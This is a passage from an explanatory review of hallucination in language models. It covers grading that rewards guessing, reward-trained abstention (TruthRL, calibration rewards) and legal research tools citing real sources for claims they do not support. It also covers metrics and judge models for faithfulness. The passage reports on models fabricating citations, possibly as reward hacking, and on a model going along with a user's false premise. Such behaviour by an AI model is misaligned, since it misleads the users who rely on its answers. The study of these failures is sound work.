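| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The American SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams have done so too. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, because developers would never agree on a single unstated penalty, and a model tuned to one penalty would do badly under another. They also want the rule in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if dozens of better-known tests reward guessing.

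Under a threshold of 0.5, the SimpleQA results above would come to −4 points per 100 questions for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini. Neither model had been told of a penalty, so this isn't a fair prediction of how they would do under one. But a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 0, higher than either model. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious of the two, was wrong on more than half the questions it answered.

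### Does the reward cause the guessing?

Like benchmarks, post-training may reward guessing. Developers often have people choose between answers, train a *reward model* to predict their choices, and use it to score the language model's output. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that these people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference.

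Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect in references, using 900 questions on law, science and medicine. The main analysis compared twelve open-weight models from different stages of training. Across all the questions, the fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models, but not in the three base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, such as their number, but not on whether the citations existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

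This fits the theory that rewards encourage fabrication, but Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Post-training did not increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, which contradicted a preregistered prediction. Another possible explanation is that post-trained models invent citations because they have learned to do what users ask. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring whether fabrication changes.

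In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for short factual answers, using *reinforcement learning*. A model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One version of the reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention.

The training method samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, the two-way reward gives both −1, so the model learns to prefer neither, whereas the three-way reward favors the abstention. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest, so the model doesn't simply learn to abstain.

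The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Further training | Passages supplied | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
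| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts, and also increased wrong answers by ten points when the model had no passages. This is much stronger evidence than the survey of benchmarks, because the two trained models differed only in their reward. A second small model, Qwen2.5 7B, showed the same pattern.

The model trained to abstain, with the three-way reward, gave fewer right answers than the one with the two-way reward, by about 6 points without passages and 8 with them. It also still guessed on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Without passages, it answered 8.2% of them correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, so it would have scored better by abstaining on all of them.

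### Finding the right amount of abstention

Wei and colleagues' reward in effect sets a fixed threshold of 0.5 for answering. As *TIAR* (2026) explains, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, which is more than an abstention earns only if $p$ is above 0.5. *TIAR* proposes a larger reward for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

*KARL* (2026) found that a fixed three-way reward can also lead a model to abstain on everything. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in these groups abstention always gets the higher reward. The model may never recover, because it no longer produces the right answers that would teach it otherwise. In contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without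 a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

None of these methods lets a user choose the threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to follow a given threshold, using the instruction that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, mathematics problems with a random threshold each time and applied the matching penalty. In early tests, the model abstained at about the same rate whatever the threshold was, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

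Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence $c$ with each answer, and a simple rule withheld the answer if $c$ was below the user's threshold. One of their rewards was $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is $p$, the average reward is $2pc-c^2$, which is highest when $c=p$, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately.

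This worked much better. On a hard set of mathematics problems, abstention improved the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers by more than it improved GPT-5's (0.806 against 0.207 on a logarithmic scale). These figures measure the gain over answering everything, so they don't mean the small model was better at mathematics. On SimpleQA, the small model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models from 2025, although it had been trained only on mathematics and answered far fewer questions correctly.

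That supports the claim in OpenAI's summary that a model can detect its limits even if it has little other knowledge. It also suggests that putting a threshold in the instructions, as the benchmark proposal does, won't be enough unless models learn to apply it.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers think that no training can solve the problem. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the one correct output, which a function $f$ gives for every input. The proof uses Cantor's *diagonalization*. It lists all the models as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all the questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, then defines $f$ so that $f(s_i)$ always differs from $h_i(s_i)$. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. A variation of the argument makes every model wrong about infinitely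 many questions.

The proof is valid, but its definition of hallucination is very broad. It includes failures on problems that would take any computer too long to solve, and it counts "I don't know" as an error whenever $f$ gives a real answer. The proof also constructs the truth specifically to make the models fail, so it doesn't estimate how often they will be wrong about questions that people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this last objection. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that are still a tiny share of those that come up.

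Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that if a model answers any question outside its training data, some possible truth would make the answer wrong. They also say their theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the ground-truth function $f$ from a source such as a database.

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a list of questions and answers could answer those questions, do sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. It would fail as a base model because its output wouldn't match the training text, which would make $\delta$ large, but users don't need a chatbot to match that text. The counterexample shows that hallucination isn't logically necessary, but it leaves open the harder problem of whether a model can keep its breadth and still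 abstain in the right places.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that fabrication can't be trained away. In their view, a model built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, has to continue the text and cannot detect that it lacks a fact. A low probability only means that a phrase is unusual, and a model trained to abstain would merely reproduce "I don't know" where similar text had appeared in training. They propose a separate program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

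The first part of this objection is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text. The second part can be tested, because if abstention were unrelated to whether the model could answer correctly, it would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. In Wei and colleagues' experiment without passages, the model trained to abstain gave 68% fewer wrong answers than the one trained with the two-way reward, but only 16% fewer right ones. Something in the model must therefore separate the questions it can answer from many of those it can't, whether or not that counts as knowing its own ignorance. The Licensing Oracle, meanwhile, can only confirm facts that someone has already put in its store.

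### Whether users would accept it

Another objection is that people may not want a model that abstains. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an essay on Live Science, Wei Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question and would leave a chatbot that often declined to answer. Xing adds that working out whether an answer is certain enough takes more computing than guessing, and would still do so if computing became cheaper.

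The amount of computing needed depends on the method. Comparing many sampled answers takes a lot, but Wu and colleagues' model outputs a confidence estimate with a single answer, which should add little computing once training is complete.

The point about users is harder to dismiss. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, which aren't typical of what people ask, but a model that abstained as often on ordinary questions would irritate users. Letting users set the threshold for abstaining would help, since someone trying to remember the name of a film can tolerate a guess that a pharmacist can't. Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the whole answer and highlighting the doubtful claims, so users still have something to read. This was less effective than withholding answers, with a gain of 0.183 on the same scale as the 0.806 above, and the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only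 0.019.

A system with access to search can look for the answer before giving up. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) therefore proposes training search agents with a reward for abstaining. The size of the reward depends on how likely the agent is to answer each question correctly, and it falls if the agent starts to abstain too often.

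The theorems give no reason to expect errors once the right text is in the context. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate about a supplied text, because a program could compare the answer with the text and discard any mistakes. When Wei and colleagues supplied retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 54.1% of the questions wrongly before further training and 18.8% after it learned to abstain. Some of the passages were irrelevant or wrong, so not all of these errors came from misreading.

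## The view that a supplied text does not solve the problem

People who doubt that supplying a text solves the problem rely mainly on errors like Llama's, made with passages in the context. They agree that the text helps, but argue that an answer can still depart from it at several points between the question and the final sentence, and that a citation then makes the error look trustworthy.

### Where an answer leaves its source

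Some of the best-documented examples come from law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate American legal research. The tools use RAG and list the documents they find, so an outsider can partly see where an answer went wrong.

The search may return the wrong passage. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. Finding the right source can also take legal reasoning. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI was asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline, which is a question about negligence, but it retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

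A passage can also match the question without settling it, because the passage comes from another jurisdiction or a later court has overruled it. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

A model can still misread a relevant passage it has been given. In a dispute over the online world Second Life, the court's opinion mentioned that the defendant, the company behind Second Life, had announced it would recognize users' intellectual property. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that the court itself had recognized this property.

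What a model learned in training can also fill a gap in the supplied text or override it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may apply a general rule that was common in its training data instead of an exception in the retrieved text. Outsiders can't easily confirm that an error came from training. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The error seems to have come from a 1996 court case that the search had found, although it looks made up.

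Finally, an answer may cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI gave a real case by a different judge. The search had probably matched the name to a plaintiff called William Luther, and the model then attributed the opinion to Wilgarten.

A *search failure* occurs when the right passage never reaches the context, and a *reading failure* occurs when the passage is there but the answer departs from it. A better search program can prevent search failures, and pasting in the right document avoids them altogether, but neither prevents reading failures.

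### The health questions

An early study, *Dr ChatGPT tell me what I want to hear* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2023), found that supplying a text could make ChatGPT's answers worse. The researchers asked it 100 yes-or-no questions about treatments, such as whether drinking vinegar will dissolve a stuck fish bone (it won't). Without a supplied text, ChatGPT answered 80% of the questions correctly.

For 35 of the questions, they then added a web page to the prompt, trying up to three pages in favor of each treatment and up to three against, one at a time. They told ChatGPT to consider the page along with its own knowledge. Accuracy fell to 63%. When ChatGPT reversed its answer after getting a page, the new answer was wrong 68% of the time.

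The two percentages cover different sets of questions, which may explain part of the gap. More importantly, many of the pages were wrong. "Supporting" evidence in this study means a page that favors the treatment, whether or not the treatment works. For 23 of the 35 questions, ChatGPT got three pages favoring the treatment and three opposing it, so a model that always agreed with the page would have been right exactly half the time on those questions. A good search engine should return correct pages more often than that.

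Koopman and Zuccon conclude that even correct evidence lowers accuracy, but grouping pages by whether they favor a treatment doesn't establish this. An earlier version of the paper, Zuccon and Koopman (2023), attributed the drop to incorrect evidence, a claim that is easier to defend. CSIRO (2024) also publicized a fall to 28% when ChatGPT was given a page and could answer "unsure". That score should be compared with the 33% ChatGPT got without a page when it could also answer "unsure". Both scores are low because "unsure" counted as wrong.

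The study shows that a bad page could make ChatGPT wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right. That wrong answer might still be faithful to the page. But ChatGPT was easy to sway in general at the time, since rewording the questions as negatives, with no page, cut its accuracy to 56%.

### The legal research tools

The legal study tested a stronger claim. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, had said its product "does not make up facts".

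Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted most of their 202 questions and registered the set publicly before the main tests, so they couldn't pick questions because the tools did badly on them. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 22 with a false premise and 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. They ran the tests in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

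An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. For example, it would be a hallucination to say correctly that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning. Accurately repeating an overruled case would also be a hallucination, even though the answer is faithful to its source. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused to respond, missed the point of the question or gave correct information without a source.

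| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. This figure may exaggerate the benefit of search, because GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which encourages guessing. The Practical Law tool had a lower rate mostly because it left questions unanswered. On the questions it did answer, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4.

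Magesh and colleagues then compared the hallucinated answers with the retrieved documents to find likely causes. An answer could have more than one.

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
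| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Most of the LexisNexis tool's problems came from failing to find the right source, while Westlaw's tool more often found the right source but misused it. Based on the two tables combined, misreading or bad reasoning contributed to errors in about 20% of all Westlaw's answers and 5% of LexisNexis's. The split between retrieval and reasoning problems is approximate, because the tools don't reveal which excerpts of a document reached the model. If an answer relied on a source that didn't apply, the excerpt may have left out the crucial fact, or the model may have ignored it.

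### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested the Practical Law tool instead of Westlaw's main tool. The Practical Law tool searches guides and checklists, not cases and statutes, and Thomson Reuters objected that it wasn't meant for the use the study made of it. LawSites (2024), a legal technology blog, reported that the Practical Law tool had accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, but that Westlaw's tool corrected the mistake when Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker tried the same question.

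Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and the tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three legal research tools.

LexisNexis said that its own data showed a much lower rate, that the researchers used a broad definition of hallucination, and that it had since released a better version. It also stressed the word "linked" in its promise, meaning that users could click through to the cited document. But a link to a real document doesn't make the claim correct. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also count as "hallucination-free" in this sense.

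Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, made a better objection in a response published by Thomson Reuters. He wrote that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask, and that internal tests on realistic questions showed about 90% accuracy. Magesh and colleagues accept that they chose hard questions and that their rates aren't estimates for everyday use. They were testing whether RAG had solved the problem, as the advertising implied, and Dahn's own figure supports them because it means about one answer in ten was inaccurate.

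### Later tests

There have been few later tests, and they measure different things. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks. For *VLAIR* (2025), the testing company Vals AI put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT with web search and to three specialized legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). LLRX reports that the legal tools were accurate 78% to 81% of the time and ChatGPT 80%. Lawyers working without AI scored 69%.

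These results suggest that the tools can do better than humans and still get about a fifth of answers wrong. They don't show whether the tools in the Stanford study improved, because the published results don't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. At least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025).

A randomized trial with 127 law students had more encouraging results for supplied text. According to LLRX's summary, students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with RAG, had about the same hallucination rate in their work as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without RAG produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

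Courts are also seeing errors in briefs that cite real cases. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision quoted in LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a federal appeals court criticized a lawyer over a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should look for such errors by checking whether a source supports the claim for the relevant place, date and stage of a case.

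### Whether users can catch the errors

Those who favor supplied texts reply that users can check a wrong answer if it is tied to a passage. Dahn argued that the references in Westlaw's answers typically let users find mistakes quickly. This is an advantage over having the model answer from memory.

Checking citations can take a lot of work. A single search usually exposes an invented case, but to catch a real case cited for the wrong claim, someone has to read the relevant part and decide whether it still applies. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and could contain many claims to check. The tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law, which would hide the source for the claims most likely to be false.

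Software can do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether five models could find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false, though newer models may do better.

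Some of these errors come from the search, not the model, as defenders of supplied texts can also point out, and users who follow Willison's advice and paste in the right text avoid them. But pasting in the right text wouldn't have prevented the misreading behind many of Westlaw's errors. A better model might have, since Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

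### The questions that divide the three views

The three views lead to different predictions about whether models can detect gaps in their knowledge. If fabrication is a habit of guessing, models should have some internal signal that separates facts they have learned from facts they haven't, and training should be able to make them use it to abstain at the right times. People who want models to answer from retrieved text expect that signal to be weak for rare facts, so a system that always searches should beat one that searches only when the signal indicates a gap. Those who doubt that a supplied text solves the problem also expect that a model may detect a gap in its memory but miss one in the passage.

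A second dispute is over whether a model follows the supplied text or its memory when the two conflict. Supplying facts works only if the model usually follows the text. Skeptics expect mixed results, with models sometimes keeping a strong but wrong memory over a correct passage and sometimes accepting a bad passage over a correct memory. The guessing theory is little help here because it mainly concerns facts that the model lacks.

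The views also differ on how much models will add to a supplied text. If supplying a text works as its supporters hope, a clear instruction to use only that text should nearly eliminate unsupported additions. The guessing theory predicts that models will invent most when the text doesn't contain the answer, and that rewarding them for saying it doesn't will reduce this. Skeptics expect even the best models to keep making some unsupported additions despite both the instruction and the training.

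The last question is whether search and citations keep answers faithful to their sources. Supporters of supplying a text expect invented sources to become rare and the remaining errors to be easy to trace. Skeptics agree about the invented sources but expect many real ones to be cited for claims they don't support. If guessing is the main cause of hallucination, search should help when it finds the answer, but models should go back to fabricating when it fails.

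## How faithfulness to a source is measured and how far the measures can be trusted

Testing these predictions means counting how often answers depart from their sources. Magesh and colleagues graded their legal answers by hand, but that would take too long for dozens of models and thousands of documents, so most studies use software. The software can give very different scores to the same answer, as a small example shows. Suppose a profile of Marrick Gauges reads:

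> Marrick Gauges moved to Hull in 1985. It makes pressure gauges for breweries. It employs 60 people. Its newest gauge can burst above 10 bar.

A model summarizes it like this:

> Marrick Gauges moved to Hull, a port, in 1985. It makes pressure gauges for breweries and employs 80 people.

The summary makes four claims. The profile supports the move and the product, and it contradicts the figure of 80 employees. The fourth claim, that Hull is a port, is true but isn't in the profile. The summary also leaves out the warning about the newest gauge, which matters more to a brewery than anything else in the profile.

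### Entailment

One way to check a summary against its source is to use natural language inference, a task in which a classifier estimates the probability that one sentence implies (or *entails*) another, contradicts it, or does neither. By 2020 such classifiers performed almost as well as people on pairs of sentences, but when researchers used one to check whole summaries, its accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing.

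Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to length. The classifiers had trained on single sentences, and they did badly when the input was a whole document. In one example, the last of three summary sentences had no support in the document, yet the classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary. Laban and colleagues instead compared every document sentence with every summary sentence. The table gives the entailment scores for that example:

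| | Document sentence 1 | Document sentence 2 | Document sentence 3 | Document sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest score in each row, which is the best support for that summary sentence. Here the highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The low third score corresponds to the unsupported sentence, and the summary's score is the average of the three, 0.67. A second version uses all the scores in each row and reached a *balanced accuracy* of 74.4% on six collections of summaries that people had checked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so guessing gets 50%.

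A perfect entailment classifier would reject both sentences of the Marrick summary, because each contains one claim that the profile doesn't support. The summary would therefore score 0, although half of its claims are right.

Comparing sentences in pairs can also miss errors that appear only when a reader combines them. *MiniCheck* (2024) cites an interview about whether airlines can control bad weather and labor problems. A guest replies, "I believe those are in their control", and then adds, "Weather, I understand". A summary reported that experts disagree with the airlines on both points. The first remark alone supports the summary, but the second withdraws the claim about weather.

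A measure may also depend more on shared wording than on meaning. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) trained a simple classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap, then sorted summaries by how well the classifier judged them. Every measure tested was most accurate on the summaries the classifier got right, and even the best performed poorly on the hard cases.

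The software company Vectara uses a small classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), for its public leaderboard. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at Vectara, describes the procedure. Each language model is asked to summarize a set of short articles, with a median length of about 217 words, using only what each article contains. HHEM then labels each summary as consistent or hallucinated, and the leaderboard reports the share that are hallucinated. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters and needs little compute, but its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8% across four collections of human-checked summaries.

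### Asking both texts the same questions

If a summary is faithful, a question about its contents should get the same answer from the summary and from the source. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) turned this idea into a measure called QAGS. It picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and one model writes questions that have these as answers. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. QAGS scores each pair of answers by how many words they share, and the average is the summary's score.

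In one QAGS example, a model was asked to name the attacker in a news story about a knife attack in London. It answered "Faisal Khan" from the summary and "Usman Khan" from the article, so a reader can see exactly what went wrong. On one collection of news summaries, QAGS scores correlated at 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.30 for the best of the older measures, which count words shared with a reference summary. On a collection of much more condensed summaries, however, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17.

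The Marrick summary contains seven names and noun phrases that could become questions. The summary and the profile would yield the same answer to five of them, including where the firm moved and what it makes. The question "What is Hull?" has no answer in the profile and scores zero. The answers about the workforce, "80 people" and "60 people", share one word out of two and score half a point. The total is 5.5 out of 7, or 79%, which includes half a point for a false number because the word "people" matched.

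QAGS can also make the opposite error and count a mismatch when both answers are right. For a story about mummified birds, the question of where they were found got the answers "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt", which have no words in common. Wang and colleagues checked 400 sets of questions and answers by hand and found this problem in 8% of them. More seriously, the model had wrongly answered 32.5% of the questions when using the article. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, but the score would still depend on which questions were asked. A long sentence with many correct names produces many easy questions, and these can outweigh one serious error.

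### Splitting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, judged whole sentences too coarse a unit. In biographies written by ChatGPT, sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information. FActScore therefore has a language model split the answer into *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each claim against a source $C$. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in an answer $y$, the score is the share that the source supports:

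$$
f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,a\text{ is supported by }C\,].
$$

A model's score is the average over all the questions it didn't decline to answer. The Marrick summary scores 2 out of 4, or 50%.

Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the source, so their scores measure factuality. The same calculation measures faithfulness if $C$ is the supplied text. Using an encyclopedia as $C$ would raise the Marrick summary's score to 75%, because an encyclopedia would support the claim that Hull is a port.

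The formula gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong date of death counts no more than a wrong middle name. It also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these conditions hold there fairly well. Even so, among 30 claims by the search engine Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found three labeling mistakes and one label that came from a Wikipedia page contradicting itself. In seven other cases, annotators had to read the whole page, and often the only sign of an error was that the page didn't mention the claim.

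The score also depends on how the program splits the answer into claims. According to *Molecular Facts* (2024), different methods produce from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography on average. "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can be one claim, or it can be three about the medal, the event and the date. If only the date is wrong, the sentence scores 0% as one claim and 67% as three. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) points out that splitting errors also count against the model that wrote the answer. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds that a split claim can be true without representing what the original sentence said.

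Newer methods try to preserve an answer's meaning when splitting it into claims. *TriQua* (2026) gives the splitting model the question and the surrounding context, so that a one-word answer such as "Hull" can become a checkable claim. But shorter claims aren't always easier to judge. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models struggled to give logically consistent verdicts on single claims.

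Checking every claim is expensive, too. *MiniCheck* calculates that a biography of 110 to 150 words needs 130 to 205 separate checks if each claim is compared with five documents. Its own checker, which has 770 million parameters, examines whole sentences without needing to split them into claims first. It matched GPT-4 on a benchmark of ten datasets at a four-hundredth of the cost.

### What precision leaves out

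The Marrick summary scores 0%, 79% and 50% on the three measures, even if all the software works perfectly. The table also shows the scores for two shorter summaries, one without the two unsupported claims and one containing only the claim that Marrick moved to Hull in 1985.

| Measure | Original summary | Unsupported claims deleted | Only the move to Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, by sentence | 0% | 100% | 100% |
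| Question answering | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Claim splitting | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the profile's four facts included | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The first three measures are forms of *precision*, the share of what an answer contains that is supported. None of them takes account of what it leaves out, so a brewery could read a summary with a perfect score and not learn that the gauge can burst. The last row is a measure of *coverage*. (Researchers call this "recall", which has nothing to do with recall from a model's memory.)

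QuestEval, which *TRUE* (2022) describes, offers one remedy by writing questions from the source as well as the summary. A question such as "Above what pressure can the newest gauge burst?" has no answer in the Marrick summary, so the omission lowers the score. The program must still decide which facts are worth a question, since a summary has to leave out most of a long document.

SAFE, a method for checking long answers against the web, takes a different approach to coverage. A language model runs Google searches to check each claim, and the score then combines precision with the number of supported claims. As Bang and colleagues explain, the target number $K$ reflects the length of answer that people prefer. If $S$ of an answer's $n$ claims are supported, then

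$$
P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.
$$

An answer with 32 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but scores only 0.67 when $K$ is 64. Models can therefore rank differently on this score than on precision. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8%, but scored 0.735 at $K=64$, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.950. The formula counts all facts equally, so any true statement about Marrick would raise the score as much as the warning would.

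### Judge models

Entailment classifiers and claim splitting are still in use, but large language models can now read a whole document and grade an answer directly. A model used this way is called a *judge model*, and several newer leaderboards rely on them. When Tamber and colleagues compared detectors on their four collections of summaries, GPT-4o had the best average balanced accuracy, 77.4%, judging each summary as a whole with no special training for the task. When it checked lists of claims instead, using a different prompt, it got 73.0%.

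Google's FACTS Grounding is a well-documented test of this kind. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, had people write 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Grading has two stages:

1. Judge models decide whether the response really addresses the request. If someone asks why a company's revenue fell and the response says only that it "faced challenges", the response is faithful but useless, and it fails.
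2. Judge models decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response.

The original panel consisted of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A response failed the first stage only if all three agreed that it should. For the second, the score was the average of the pass rates that the three judges gave. The Marrick summary would fail outright because of the 80 employees. The one-sentence version would pass the second stage, so its fate would depend on whether the judges considered it an adequate summary. They weren't very good at such decisions: their macro-F1 scores against human labels were between 55 and 61. (Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for each type of response, and 100 is perfect.)

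Some judges had to label each sentence of a response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support. Their prompt includes the rule "You should not employ world knowledge unless it is truly trivial", so they must decide for themselves whether a fact, such as Hull being a port, is trivial.

Small changes to a judge's prompt could greatly change its verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven versions of the prompt with each judge and compared the verdicts with human labels. GPT-4o accepted between 18% and 98% of the responses that people had marked as unsupported, depending on the version. With the versions the researchers finally chose, GPT-4o still accepted 32% of these responses, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%.

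### Why the error rates matter

The current version of the test uses newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested both on 320 responses that people had graded. Each had a macro-F1 of about 65, but on unsupported responses the F1 was 46 for Gemini and 50 for GPT-5. The published figures imply that GPT-5 caught about 68% of the unsupported responses and wrongly rejected 27% of the supported ones, while Gemini caught 49% and wrongly rejected 17%. Nearly four-fifths of the responses were supported, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with people more often than either judge did, without catching any unsupported responses. For this reason, researchers don't rely on plain accuracy here.

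False alarms have a large effect when most answers are good. If a share $h$ of a model's responses are unfaithful, and a judge catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the rest, the share that it rejects is

$$
hc+(1-h)f .
$$

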